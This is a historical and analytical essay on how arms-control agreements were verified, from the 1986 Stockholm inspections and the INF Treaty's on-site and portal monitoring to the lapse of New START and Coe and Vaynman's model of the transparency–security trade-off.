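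The Stockholm Document, which the conference adopted in September 1986, required countries to announce exercises of 13,000 or more troops at least 42 days ahead. A country that suspected another of breaking the rules could send up to four inspectors to check from the ground, the air or both. The host had to answer within 24 hours, admit them within 36 hours of the request and let them stay for 48 hours. It could not refuse, but no country had to accept more than three inspections a year. American officers carried out the first inspection on Soviet soil in August 1987, at an exercise near Minsk.

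These inspectors watched troops in the field and had no access to weapons factories, so the Soviet Union risked fewer secrets than it would under a missile treaty. But this was the first time it had accepted compulsory inspection of its armed forces on its own territory.

Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and wanted the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, arguing in part that it could not verify a ban. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismographs near each country's test site. American scientists had the first station in Kazakhstan recording by July, roughly 200 km from Semipalatinsk, the main Soviet test site, and two more stations followed.

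The instruments showed that the hard rock there was quiet and carried high-frequency waves well, which would help seismologists detect small explosions. They recorded no Soviet nuclear tests, because there were none until February 1987, and then the Soviets had the Americans switch the instruments off during each test. The stations were more useful as a precedent and a source of geological data than as a check on Soviet testing. They also helped Gorbachev's campaign for a test ban.

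### Measuring each other's bombs in 1988

The Reagan administration also said the Soviets had probably exceeded the 150-kiloton limit on underground tests set by a 1974 treaty, which the Senate had not yet approved. It had worked out the size of Soviet tests from distant seismographs. But an explosion at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, produces a stronger signal far away than an equal one in Nevada, where the underlying rock absorbs more of the waves.

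The magnitude of an explosion rises by only about 0.75 each time its power grows tenfold, so a small correction to the magnitude greatly changes the estimated power. If the Kazakh rock adds 0.3 to the magnitude and analysts ignore this, they will estimate a legal 150-kiloton test at about 375 kilotons. American seismologists agreed that a correction was necessary but disagreed about its size.

The Reagan administration preferred to measure nuclear tests at the test site. Technicians would lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb, and the shock wave would crush the cable from the bottom up. They could calculate the power of the explosion by recording how fast the cable shortened. Soviet officials favored seismographs, which did not require foreigners at the site.

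The two governments tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on September 14. Each side could compare its seismograph readings with close-up measurements of how powerful the two explosions were. The experiment helped negotiators finish new verification rules in 1990, and the 150-kiloton limit finally took effect that December.

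American officials suspected a violation partly because of an assumption about geology, which they could check only with Soviet cooperation. Two explosions still could not show whether every earlier Soviet test had been legal.

### The American demand for inspections

The slogan "anytime, anywhere" came from the chemical weapons talks before it was applied to missiles. In 1984 American officials debated how much access to demand in a chemical weapons ban. Coe and Vaynman quote the Defense Department's civilian leaders as wanting "unimpeded" visits to all military and government-owned sites. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs and the State Department objected that the United States should not propose terms it could not accept itself. Coe and Vaynman write that the United States had sometimes made such proposals because it was confident that the Soviets would refuse and look bad.

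On March 12, 1987, the United States made a similar demand in the missile talks in Geneva. Each side would list every place where it made, stored or based the missiles, and inspectors would visit these at short notice. About 200 people from each side would live at six to 14 facilities in the other's country. Inspectors could also go to any suspicious site on demand. A reporter's source conceded that the Soviets could ask to visit CIA headquarters, but he expected "mutual restraint", since the Americans would then ask to visit the headquarters of the KGB, the Soviet security service.

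Accounts of the Soviet response differ. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified records, says that on April 14 Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz a deeper inspection system than the Americans were ready for. Yuli Vorontsov, who led the Soviet delegation, said that American inspectors would stop at the factory gates, whereas the Soviet Union wanted to let them inside. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's account is less favorable. The Soviet draft treaty of April 27 included most of the American measures but left out inspections of suspicious sites. It went further in a few places, for example by demanding access to American bases in other countries. The agency said Soviet negotiators could not explain important parts of their own plan.

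The agency was writing for the Senate and had reason to credit American persistence for the treaty. But both accounts can be true, because Gorbachev had made a political decision before his officials worked out the details. The officials at first assumed that inspectors would just count the missiles they were shown, and only later agreed that inspectors could look in any structure at the site large enough to hide one.

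### Washington's retreat

In late August 1987, with the Soviets now asking for access to places Western governments wanted closed, Reagan approved a much smaller inspection plan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Seek Limits for On-Site Arms Verification, Officials Say* reported that American negotiators would drop the demand for a permanent presence at missile factories and sharply limit visits to suspicious sites. The CIA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Energy Department did not want Soviet inspectors near intelligence equipment or nuclear weapons technology. Britain and West Germany had similar worries about their own bases.

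Inspections of American factories could have exposed other secrets, including stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard to detect by radar. Officials had nicknamed the original plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because, in theory, it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA recommended against any on-site inspections.

The administration's second reason was that a total ban was easier to check, as Perry had argued about mobile ICBMs. Until July 22, when Gorbachev accepted the elimination of intermediate-range missiles everywhere, the two sides had planned to let each keep 100 warheads, which for the Soviets meant about 33 SS-20s. Under that plan, factories, test flights and training could have continued. Under a total ban, a hidden force would become less reliable each year without test flights.

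American officials told the Los Angeles Times that the objections of the agencies and allies were the main reason and the total ban was a secondary one. This seems likely, because although a total ban made searches less necessary, stealth technology would have been just as secret under a partial ban. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator on these missiles, later wrote that the demand for near-certainty had begun to look like "a very expensive trade off".

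The retreat from the factories lasted only about two months. In October the Soviets disclosed that the first stage of the SS-25, which they could keep, looked much like that of the banned SS-20. They proposed that Americans watch the gates of the Votkinsk plant in the Urals region, which assembled the SS-25 and had assembled SS-20s. The United States agreed and opened a rocket plant in Utah to Soviet monitors in return.

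The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on December 8, 1987, allowed short-notice inspections at listed sites and portal monitoring at these two plants, but not searches of suspicious places elsewhere.

### Why Soviet policy changed

Gorbachev wanted to reduce military spending. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes him as believing that the arms race was ruining the Soviet economy. In January 1986 Anatoly Chernyaev, soon to be Gorbachev's foreign policy aide, wrote in his diary that reviving the country meant freeing it from that burden. This explains why Gorbachev sought agreements, but only indirectly why he accepted inspectors. The United States would not sign a treaty without effective verification, so he had to accept some inspection to get one.

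In February 1987 Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to reach a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, arguing that doing so early would improve his chances of a larger agreement on long-range weapons before Reagan left office. Soviet leaders also badly wanted the American Pershing II missiles removed from West Germany. Gorbachev called them "a gun pressed to our temple".

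Gorbachev was willing to work around his generals to get the treaty. In April he agreed to give up the Oka, a new missile whose range, by Soviet figures, was below the treaty's 500 km threshold. He and Shevardnadze kept Akhromeyev out of the part of the meeting where they conceded it. The defense minister, Sergey Sokolov, called the decision a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced him in May, after a West German amateur pilot flew a small plane through Soviet air defenses and landed beside Red Square. The Oka dispute was about giving up a weapon rather than accepting inspectors, and the clearest recorded case of Gorbachev's government overruling the military on inspection is the August 1986 vote.

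Soviet officials had also changed their minds about what inspectors could learn. Two former Soviet arms control officials, Alexander Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov, recalled that several agencies studied the question and found the earlier fears exaggerated. Shevardnadze wrote that opposition to inspectors had been "basically an effort to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". He was justifying a policy he had promoted, but Akhromeyev's objection in the Politburo supports his account, because Akhromeyev also worried about embarrassment.

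Coe and Vaynman give weight to better-designed inspections, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one. Better design helps explain how the two sides settled the arrangements at Votkinsk. It explains less about why the Soviets accepted inspection at all, because American engineers only began designing factory-gate monitoring in detail in 1986, the year of the Politburo vote.

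Satellites had probably also made inspectors less threatening. In 1955 a visitor's notes could have given American bombers their targets. By 1986 the United States had been photographing Soviet bases from orbit for 25 years, and an inspector could add little about where they were. But this was already largely true by 1970, when Brezhnev's negotiators rejected every proposal for on-site inspection. The lower risk made it easier for Gorbachev to accept inspectors, but he also wanted the agreements more than Brezhnev had and was less interested in protecting the military from embarrassment. According to Coe and Vaynman, inspections could even give him better oversight of his own arms industry.

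## How the INF Treaty inspections worked, and what happened when they ended

The INF Treaty took effect on June 1, 1988, and the first American inspectors arrived in the Soviet Union a month later. The treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. For the Soviet Union this mainly meant the SS-20 and two shorter-range missiles. For the United States it meant the Pershing ballistic missiles and a cruise missile, which flies like a small pilotless jet. Each country had three years to destroy its missiles, and neither could build or test such missiles again. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

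### What each side declared

Before any inspections began, each side gave the other a list with the coordinates of every base and the number of missiles and launchers there. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, an archived copy of the text, includes these lists. The entry for an SS-20 base at Postavy, in what is now Belarus, shows nine missiles, nine launchers and nine fixed shelters for the launchers. Each side had to update its list a month after the treaty took effect and every six months after that.

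The Soviet Union declared that it had 1,752 missiles as of November 1987, not counting a cruise missile it had tested but never deployed. Of these, 895 were outside the areas where missile units operated, and without the declaration the United States could only have estimated their number.

The lists also made some violations easy to recognize. The treaty allowed an SS-20 only in a declared deployment area, at a declared support site or in transit between two such places for up to 25 days. Its presence anywhere else would be a violation whatever the excuse, much as an unauthorized uranium mine would have been under the American plan of 1946.

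One measure combined satellites with Soviet cooperation. Up to six times a year, the United States could name a base for road-mobile ICBMs, which the treaty did not ban. Within six hours, crews there had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters and move the missiles outside. They had to leave everything in view until 12 hours after the request so that a satellite could photograph it. Both sides had this right, but only the Soviet Union had such missiles.

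### The inspections

The treaty set up several kinds of on-site inspection, each with its own rules.

| Inspection | Purpose | Where | Notice before arrival | Largest team | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Check the declared numbers | Declared bases and support sites, except missile factories | 16 hours | 10 | July and August 1988 |
| Elimination | Watch the destruction of missiles and launchers | Agreed destruction sites | 72 hours | 20 | 1988–1991 |
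| Close-out | Confirm that a site had stopped all banned work | Declared sites after closing | 16 hours | 10 | Within 60 days of the scheduled closing date |
| Short-notice | Look for missiles at current and former sites | Declared sites, except missile factories and destruction sites | 16 hours | 10 | 20 a year at first, then 15, then 10, until 2001 |
| Portal monitoring | Check what left a factory | The gates of one plant in each country | None, since the inspectors lived there | 30 | Up to 13 years |

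For a short-notice inspection, the visiting side announced that a team would land at an agreed airport, such as Moscow, but did not say where it would go next. Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader named the site. The hosts then had one hour to stop any banned missiles or launchers from leaving it and nine hours to get the team there. Site officials with something to hide might therefore know for more than a day that inspectors were coming to the country, but would have only an hour to act once they knew the destination.

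At the site, the hosts gave the team a diagram and a count of everything the treaty covered. The inspectors could post people at the exits and search for up to 24 hours. They could look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile, launcher or missile stage (one of the rocket sections that burn in turn), but nothing smaller. They could examine declared missiles only from the outside, with tape measures and similar tools. If they wanted a photograph, their escorts took it with an instant camera that produced two prints, one for each government.

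These rules limited what inspectors could learn about anything except missiles. The hosts also examined the visitors' equipment on arrival. Between visits, it stayed in storage that could be opened only when both sides were present.

### The count in the summer of 1988

On January 15, 1988, Reagan ordered the creation of the On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out American inspections and escort Soviet inspectors. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the agency's official history, reports that early plans called for up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. The first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, spoke fluent Russian. One of his three deputies, chosen by the FBI, handled counterintelligence, because Soviet officers would soon be visiting American bases.

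The baseline inspections lasted 60 days. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that has put Harahan's history online, American teams carried out 114 inspections covering 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections of American sites in the United States and Western Europe. A later table from the agency lists 117 American and 34 Soviet inspections.

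At each site the inspectors compared what they saw with the declaration. A team visiting Postavy would expect nine missiles, unless an update had changed the number. Across all the baseline inspections, the two sides recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other listed items.

The inspectors also needed to know exactly what an SS-20 looked like. A team under Commander John Williams of the US Navy visited six Soviet destruction sites and picked one missile of each type at random, along with a launcher and a piece of related equipment. The team measured and weighed them, and later American teams used the results as their standard. A Soviet team did the same with American missiles.

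Tamara McKenna, a Coast Guard lieutenant who was a linguist on 34 inspections, recalled that the Soviets "went out of their way to show us everything". Lajoie told Soviet reporters in late July that all the initial inspections had gone very well. Both worked for the inspection agency, which had an interest in the treaty's success. Still, the United States had spent years trying to count these missiles from orbit, and its officers could now walk up to them and measure them.

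### Destroying the missiles

The treaty specified how to destroy each type of missile so that nobody could easily rebuild it. To eliminate an SS-20, crews blew it up inside its launch canister or burned its stages, then crushed the front section. They cut the lifting mechanism off the launcher and sawed at least 78 centimeters off the back of the vehicle. Inspectors from the other side watched and signed a record.

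Each country could also fire up to 100 of its intermediate-range missiles in the first six months. These launches could have served as tests, so the treaty barred both sides from collecting performance data from them. The missiles could transmit only unencoded signals needed for safety. Each side could keep 15 disabled missiles for display, and the Smithsonian's Air and Space Museum in Washington exhibits an SS-20 beside a Pershing II.

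The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the last of their INF missiles in May 1991. According to the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), they eliminated 1,846 Soviet missiles, including 654 SS-20s, and 846 American missiles, for a total of 2,692. Each side had also used all 60 of the short-notice inspections it was allowed by then. These inspections and the portal monitoring continued until mid-2001.

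### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20 at Votkinsk

Americans watched the Votkinsk plant, about 1,000 km northeast of Moscow, because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made the similar SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The Moscow Times (2012) calls the SS-25 the "jewel in the crown" of the Soviet missile forces, so the Soviets would not stop making it or let Americans take one apart.

The banned SS-20 and the legal SS-25 traveled in sealed canisters of similar size and weight, inside similar railcars. The Americans feared that the Soviets could ship an SS-20 out of the plant in an SS-25 canister.

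The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the difference between the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles that the negotiators relied on. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The SS-25's second stage was 3.07 meters long, compared with 2.87 meters for the SS-20's. Inspectors therefore had to detect a difference of 20 centimeters, or 7 percent, inside a closed canister.

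American inspectors were not allowed into the plant. The treaty required the Soviets to maintain a perimeter around it and send all large cargo through a single gate, with one road and one rail line. Two smaller exits had sensors. The inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle at the gate, and let it go if it was too small or light to carry an SS-20 or its longest stage. If the Soviets said a large vehicle held no missile, the inspectors could look inside. If the Soviets declared a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and take an image of its contents. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have the front of its canister opened.

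The Americans brought an X-ray system called CargoScan to take the images. A cable pulled the railcars through it, and the system measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. Those two measurements were enough to distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25 without letting the Americans study the rest of the SS-25's design.

CargoScan started working in March 1990, 20 months after the inspectors arrived. Until then, the inspectors relied on outside measurements and the eight canisters they could open each year. Suppose the plant shipped 80 missiles a year and eight of them were disguised SS-20s. Opening eight canisters at random would give a 59 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one missile were disguised, the chance would be 10 percent. A reliable scanner that examined every missile would find the disguised ones in either case.

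Colonel Douglas Englund led the first 24 Americans to Votkinsk on July 2, 1988. Colonel George Connell, who took turns with him as site commander, said he was "paid to be skeptical" and that the Soviets had to prove that nothing was wrong. By autumn, most of the inspectors worked for a private contractor, Hughes Technical Services.

Phyllis Sanders, a nurse who arrived in 1991, described working 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, watching the traffic from the plant. The 30 residents lived on about 2.5 acres. To leave, they had to ask a day ahead and go with an escort, and the Soviets often refused. Even so, Sanders attended an Easter service and dined with Soviet officials at a country house.

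### The Soviet post in Utah

The United States made no missile that raised the same problem, but the treaty gave the Soviet Union an equivalent monitoring post at Hercules Plant Number 1 in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. Colonel Anatoly Samarin arrived there with 21 inspectors on the day Englund reached Votkinsk.

The inspectors walked the two-mile fence at random times and monitored every vehicle leaving the plant, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. The Americans had to declare any cargo large enough to contain the first stage of a Pershing II. The inspectors then checked it with a measuring tape and a fixed rod, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At first they looked for anything longer than 3.68 meters and wider than 1.02 meters, but in December 1989 the two sides reduced the length to 3.25 meters.

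The Soviet inspectors lived in West Jordan, a nearby town, in a new $1.6 million apartment complex with a swimming pool and a tennis court. Their government paid, since each side covered its own inspectors' housing. Local clubs invited the inspectors, who also attended sports events with American escorts, to give talks, but the inspectors could not visit private homes.

The Soviet Union probably learned little about American missiles at Magna. The post was more useful in negotiations, because each government knew that its own inspectors could be treated the way it treated the other side's. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up how the Americans were treating Samarin's team, and Englund and Connell flew to Utah to see for themselves.

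### The scanner dispute of March 1990

CargoScan was late partly because it was complicated and partly because the two governments took until December 1989 to agree on detailed rules for using it. The Moscow Times (2015) recounts that Senator Jesse Helms and other opponents cited the delay as evidence that the treaty was unverifiable.

The Americans installed the X-ray equipment in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials raised objections about radiation safety, the storage of the magnetic tapes and joint operating procedures. On March 1 a railcar carrying a missile came through the gate. The American commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar in a building inside the American compound, where the inspectors could watch it while the two governments discussed what to do.

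On the evening of March 9, Soviet officials announced that they were taking the railcar away. Peterson protested, had photographs taken and asked the Soviets to open the canister, which they did. Two more missiles left that day after inspectors checked them by hand, without scanning them. Secretary of State James Baker formally protested to Shevardnadze. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both countries spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the scanner could measure. The scanner was operating by the end of the month.

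The inspectors could object to a shipment but could not stop it. They had to rely on the Soviet government believing that it would lose more by refusing a scan than by allowing one. In March 1990 the two countries were negotiating a larger treaty on long-range weapons, so Moscow had good reason to settle.

Another dispute began on December 25, 1993, when Russia, which had taken over the Soviet Union's role in the treaty, sent what it called a training model of a new ICBM out of Votkinsk and refused to let the Americans use their full inspection rights. Schneider writes in *The INF Treaty and New START* (2026) that the two sides eventually settled for "selective imaging". Schneider, a longtime critic of Russian compliance, considers this settlement a treaty amendment that the Senate never approved.

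### Counting warheads by their radiation

A similar problem arose at former SS-20 bases where the Soviets moved in SS-25s. The inspectors could not bring an X-ray machine to each base, but the two missiles gave off different patterns of neutrons because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one.

In the summer of 1989, Williams's team measured the neutrons coming through the canisters of both missiles at two Soviet bases. Later teams compared their own readings with these benchmarks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a missile passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark; otherwise, the hosts had to open the canister. The inspectors could also pick one canister at random for opening, whatever the readings.

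A margin of 50 percent was enough to tell one warhead from three, though it would be much too loose for studying a warhead's design. If one warhead gives a reading of 100 and three give about 300, a reading of 140 would pass and 300 would not. No one had to remove a warhead from its missile to make the comparison.

### What the inspectors could not check

The treaty did not require either country to destroy any nuclear warheads. Before crushing the front section of a missile, a country could remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance equipment. If all 654 SS-20s carried three warheads each, the Soviet Union could have kept 1,962 from those missiles alone. It could put them to other uses, but it could not legally build another ground-launched missile of this range to carry them. Checking that the warheads had been destroyed would probably have meant letting foreign inspectors see how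 they worked.

Inspectors could visit only listed sites, so a team at Postavy had no right to search a barn 10 km down the road. The baseline count therefore showed that the listed missiles were where the Soviet Union said they were, but not that the list was complete. The United States still relied on satellites and other intelligence to look for missiles elsewhere.

The Soviet Union destroyed all 239 of the SS-23 Oka missiles it declared, which Gorbachev had given up over his generals' objections. In 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had some as well, and so did Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. Soviet officials said they had transferred these missiles before signing the treaty, which covered only what the two superpowers possessed. American inspectors had visited Soviet bases in East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1988, but they had no right to enter bases belonging to the East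 German or Czechoslovak armies. The missiles were too few to change the military balance, but the United States had agreed to the treaty without knowing about them, which was a reason to doubt other Soviet declarations.

### START I and the longer list of inspections

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in July 1991, and it took effect in December 1994. Because the treaty reduced long-range missiles and bombers without banning them, inspectors had to count weapons that both sides could keep.

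The negotiators reused much of the INF system, including data exchanges, baseline visits and portal monitoring at Votkinsk. They also added new kinds of inspection, as the U.S. Department of State's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* shows. For instance, when mobile missiles and their launchers returned from an exercise, inspectors could check them. Inspectors could also look for secret assembly of mobile ICBMs through "suspect-site" inspections, but only at plants the treaty identified, not at any place that aroused suspicion.

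An official American analysis, available from the Federation of American Scientists, also describes exhibitions at which each side showed the other its missiles and bombers so that inspectors could measure them and learn to tell similar types apart. START I also banned most encoding of telemetry and required both countries to share recordings of their missile tests, settling an argument that began in the 1970s.

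START I expired in December 2009, and the American monitors left Votkinsk. New START, which replaced the expired treaty, took effect in February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, but did not restore portal monitoring. Inspectors could choose a missile at a base and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The SALT agreements had provided no direct way to check how many warheads a missile carried.

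### The 9M729 and the end of the INF Treaty

The right to INF inspections ended in mid-2001, but the ban on missiles had no time limit. According to the American account in the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, Russia had secretly begun developing a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s.

The treaty let either side test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land, and Russia apparently took advantage of this exception. According to Daniel Coats, the US director of national intelligence, Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 km, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 km. Each test might look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

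American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008. They raised it with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of a violation in July 2014. Russia apparently began deploying the disputed missile in December 2016. It first refused to acknowledge the missile, then said its range was under 480 km. The Special Verification Commission, the joint body that handled complaints under the treaty, met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the matter.

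In December 2018, Russia said it would not let the United States inspect the 9M729 missile, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear* (2018). The following month, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate its range if the United States did the same for its missile defense launchers in Romania, which Russia suspected could fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missile. Russia then showed foreign military attachés the missile's canister, which was slightly longer than the canister of a similar legal missile. Russian officials said the extra space held a bigger warhead and guidance system. The Americans did not attend and argued that displaying the canister could not establish the missile's range.

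Their point was reasonable, and it would also have applied to INF inspectors measuring the missile. Continued short-notice inspections might have made a secret deployment riskier for Russia, especially at a former INF site. But they would not have covered every Russian base, and inspectors who found the missile would still have needed flight data to prove its range.

The United States had that evidence years before the treaty ended but could not persuade Russia to give up the missile. Defense Secretary James Mattis told senators in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage but could erode other arms control agreements. The United States and Russia both suspended the treaty on February 2, 2019, and it ended six months later.

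### New START without inspectors

The two governments stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 the United States tried to restart them, but Russia refused. In February 2023, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, President Vladimir Putin suspended the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to keep to the treaty's main limits but stopped carrying out its verification provisions.

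Without inspectors, neither country could count the warheads inside the other's missiles. If a country says it has put one warhead on each of 100 missiles that can hold four, the force looks the same from above whether it carries 100 warheads or 400. According to Schneider, the State Department said in 2026 that Russia had likely exceeded the treaty's main limits more than once in recent years. Schneider also warns that, without inspections, Russia may have added many more warheads than Western estimates assume. The lack of inspections makes this hard to disprove, but it is not evidence that Russia did so.

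In September 2025, Russia offered to keep New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea. But the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). That day Trump called for nuclear experts to work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty".

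No binding agreement replaced New START when it expired. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) said that month that no negotiations were active, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentioned reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. In June, Schneider wrote that the United States still appeared to be observing the old limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* warns that budget cuts, including at the State Department and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, have reduced the US government's ability to carry out a new agreement.

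When New START expired, it also ended its ban on interfering with the other side's national technical means, a promise that dated back to the 1972 agreements. The United States and Russia still photograph each other's missile bases by satellite, as they did before those agreements, but New START no longer protects the satellites.

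## When better monitoring makes agreement possible

In 1972 the superpowers agreed on arms limits that satellites could check, and in 1987 they agreed on limits that needed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, two American political scientists, use one mathematical model to explain both agreements and many failures to agree. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, and rivals could often keep the same balance of power for less money by agreeing to arm less. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, which a state can remove by letting its rival inspect. Coe and Vaynman think states refuse inspection because a visitor who can confirm compliance may also learn how to win a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

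### A deal without inspectors

In the model, state A watches and state B may arm. In each of a series of rounds, A offers B a share of something valuable, such as territory or influence, and B accepts or fights. B can also invest secretly in weapons. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it immediately and A has to offer B more from then on. Until it succeeds, A may detect it. A can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. These are equivalent in the model, since each is a costly way to preserve A's power.

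Suppose the prize is worth 1 in each round, and each state values the next round at 95 percent of the current one. All the rounds together are then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 20. Without a deal, A expects 9 and B expects 8, and their conflict destroys the other 3. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| δ | How much a state values the next round compared with this one | 0.95 |
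| λ | The chance that one round of secret investment gives B its new weapons | 0.2 |
| k | What a round of investment costs B | 0.1 |
| τ | The chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| S | What the two sides save by avoiding conflict | 3 |
| W | B's value once it has armed | 16 or 19 |
| V | B's value if A catches and punishes it | 8 |

A closed deal relies only on A's own intelligence. A can reward B for not arming with up to the 3 units that conflict would have destroyed, which raises B's value from 8 to 11. Complying is then worth 0.95 × 11, or 10.45, to B. If B cheats, it loses 0.1 and has a 20 percent chance of reaching 16. Otherwise, it drops to 8 if A catches it, which happens with probability τ, and stays at 11 if A does not. Cheating is worth 10.62 when τ is 0.3, so B will cheat, but only 10.16 when τ is 0.5, so B will comply.

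The general condition for a closed deal is:

δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

The left side is the reward B expects to lose by cheating. B loses it if A detects the investment, and also if the weapons work, because A then learns of them anyway. The right side is what B expects to gain from arming, minus the cost. τ must be at least about 0.37 if W is 16, and at least about 0.62 if W is 19.

Even at the higher figure, with τ at 0.37, B would have about a 40 percent chance of arming before A caught it if it cheated in every round. The deal can still hold because B would risk losing a reward it could otherwise keep. The model also assumes that A never raises a false alarm. Frequent false alarms would make a deal harder to keep, since B might be punished even when it complied.

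The condition suggests which weapons states can limit without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that a country skilled in nuclear technology needs closer watching, because a secret program there would succeed sooner. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would matter less.

In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm. The savings from avoiding conflict must then reward both. Suppose each expects 8.5 without a deal and 13 if it alone arms, with the other numbers unchanged. If both are equally easy to watch, each must have about a 41 percent chance of detecting the other's cheating. But if one is an open society whose cheating its rival would detect 90 percent of the time, the open society needs only about a 22 percent chance of detecting its rival's cheating. The open society needs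 little reward to stay honest, which leaves more for its rival. This may have helped in 1972, when the Soviet Union could learn much about American weapons from public sources.

### What inspectors might learn

An open deal also relies on B's cooperation, for example by admitting inspectors. Access raises τ, but it may also teach A how to fight B more effectively. Let X be A's value from a conflict while B is open to monitoring. In the example X starts at 9, A's value without any access, and rises with whatever militarily useful information the inspectors collect. An open deal must therefore meet a second condition:

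1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

The 1 on the left is the value of the current round, which the two states have already divided. The term δX is what A could get by attacking in the next round, before B has shut out the inspectors. The remaining terms are what B could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming. Each state must get at least as much from the deal as it could get by breaking it, and there are only 20 units to share.

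If W is 16, X can rise to about 10.5 before A would do better by attacking, but if W is 19, the limit is about 9.9. A more dangerous weapon therefore makes an open deal harder, because A needs better detection but B can't safely allow as much access.

Access can also raise the amount of detection A needs. Suppose inspections raise A's value from conflict to 10 and lower B's to 7. A will no longer accept less than 10 from a deal, so B can get at most 10 instead of 11. B gains less by complying, but successful arming still brings it 16, so the required τ rises from about 0.37 to 0.46.

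Coe and Vaynman prove that if access taught A nothing useful for a conflict, some deal would always be possible, however dangerous the weapon. B would willingly allow enough inspection to make cheating not worthwhile, because the deal leaves it better off. Detection would not have to be perfect. On this account, secrecy about arming is never the basic obstacle, because a state can always choose to end it.

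The result depends on how quickly B can arm. Coe and Vaynman assume that rounds are short and that B can achieve little in any one round. If λ were 0.5 and W were 16, B would expect to gain 3.7 by cheating and to lose only 2.85, even if A detected every failed attempt. No amount of inspection would then support a deal. A's response may be slow, but A has to learn of the cheating and start responding before much has changed.

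### Warships and presidential palaces

The trade-off helps explain why governments limited some weapons between the world wars but not others. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 restricted large warships but provided for no inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor, because trained civilians could quickly become soldiers and aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers.

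Inspectors could have checked those limits. The Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919, and even the French, who distrusted Germany, admitted that the supervision worked. But Britain did not want inspectors to see how low its stocks of war material had fallen. It had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to defend France against Germany, and one minister warned in 1933 that inspection would show the French that this promise was worthless.

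In Iraq, inspections could reveal how to reach the country's ruler, Saddam Hussein. After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors searched for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons while the United States tried to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. The inspectors needed to enter his palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programs also ran his personal security, and the CIA had placed agents on some inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites even though it had suspended the programs by 1996. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

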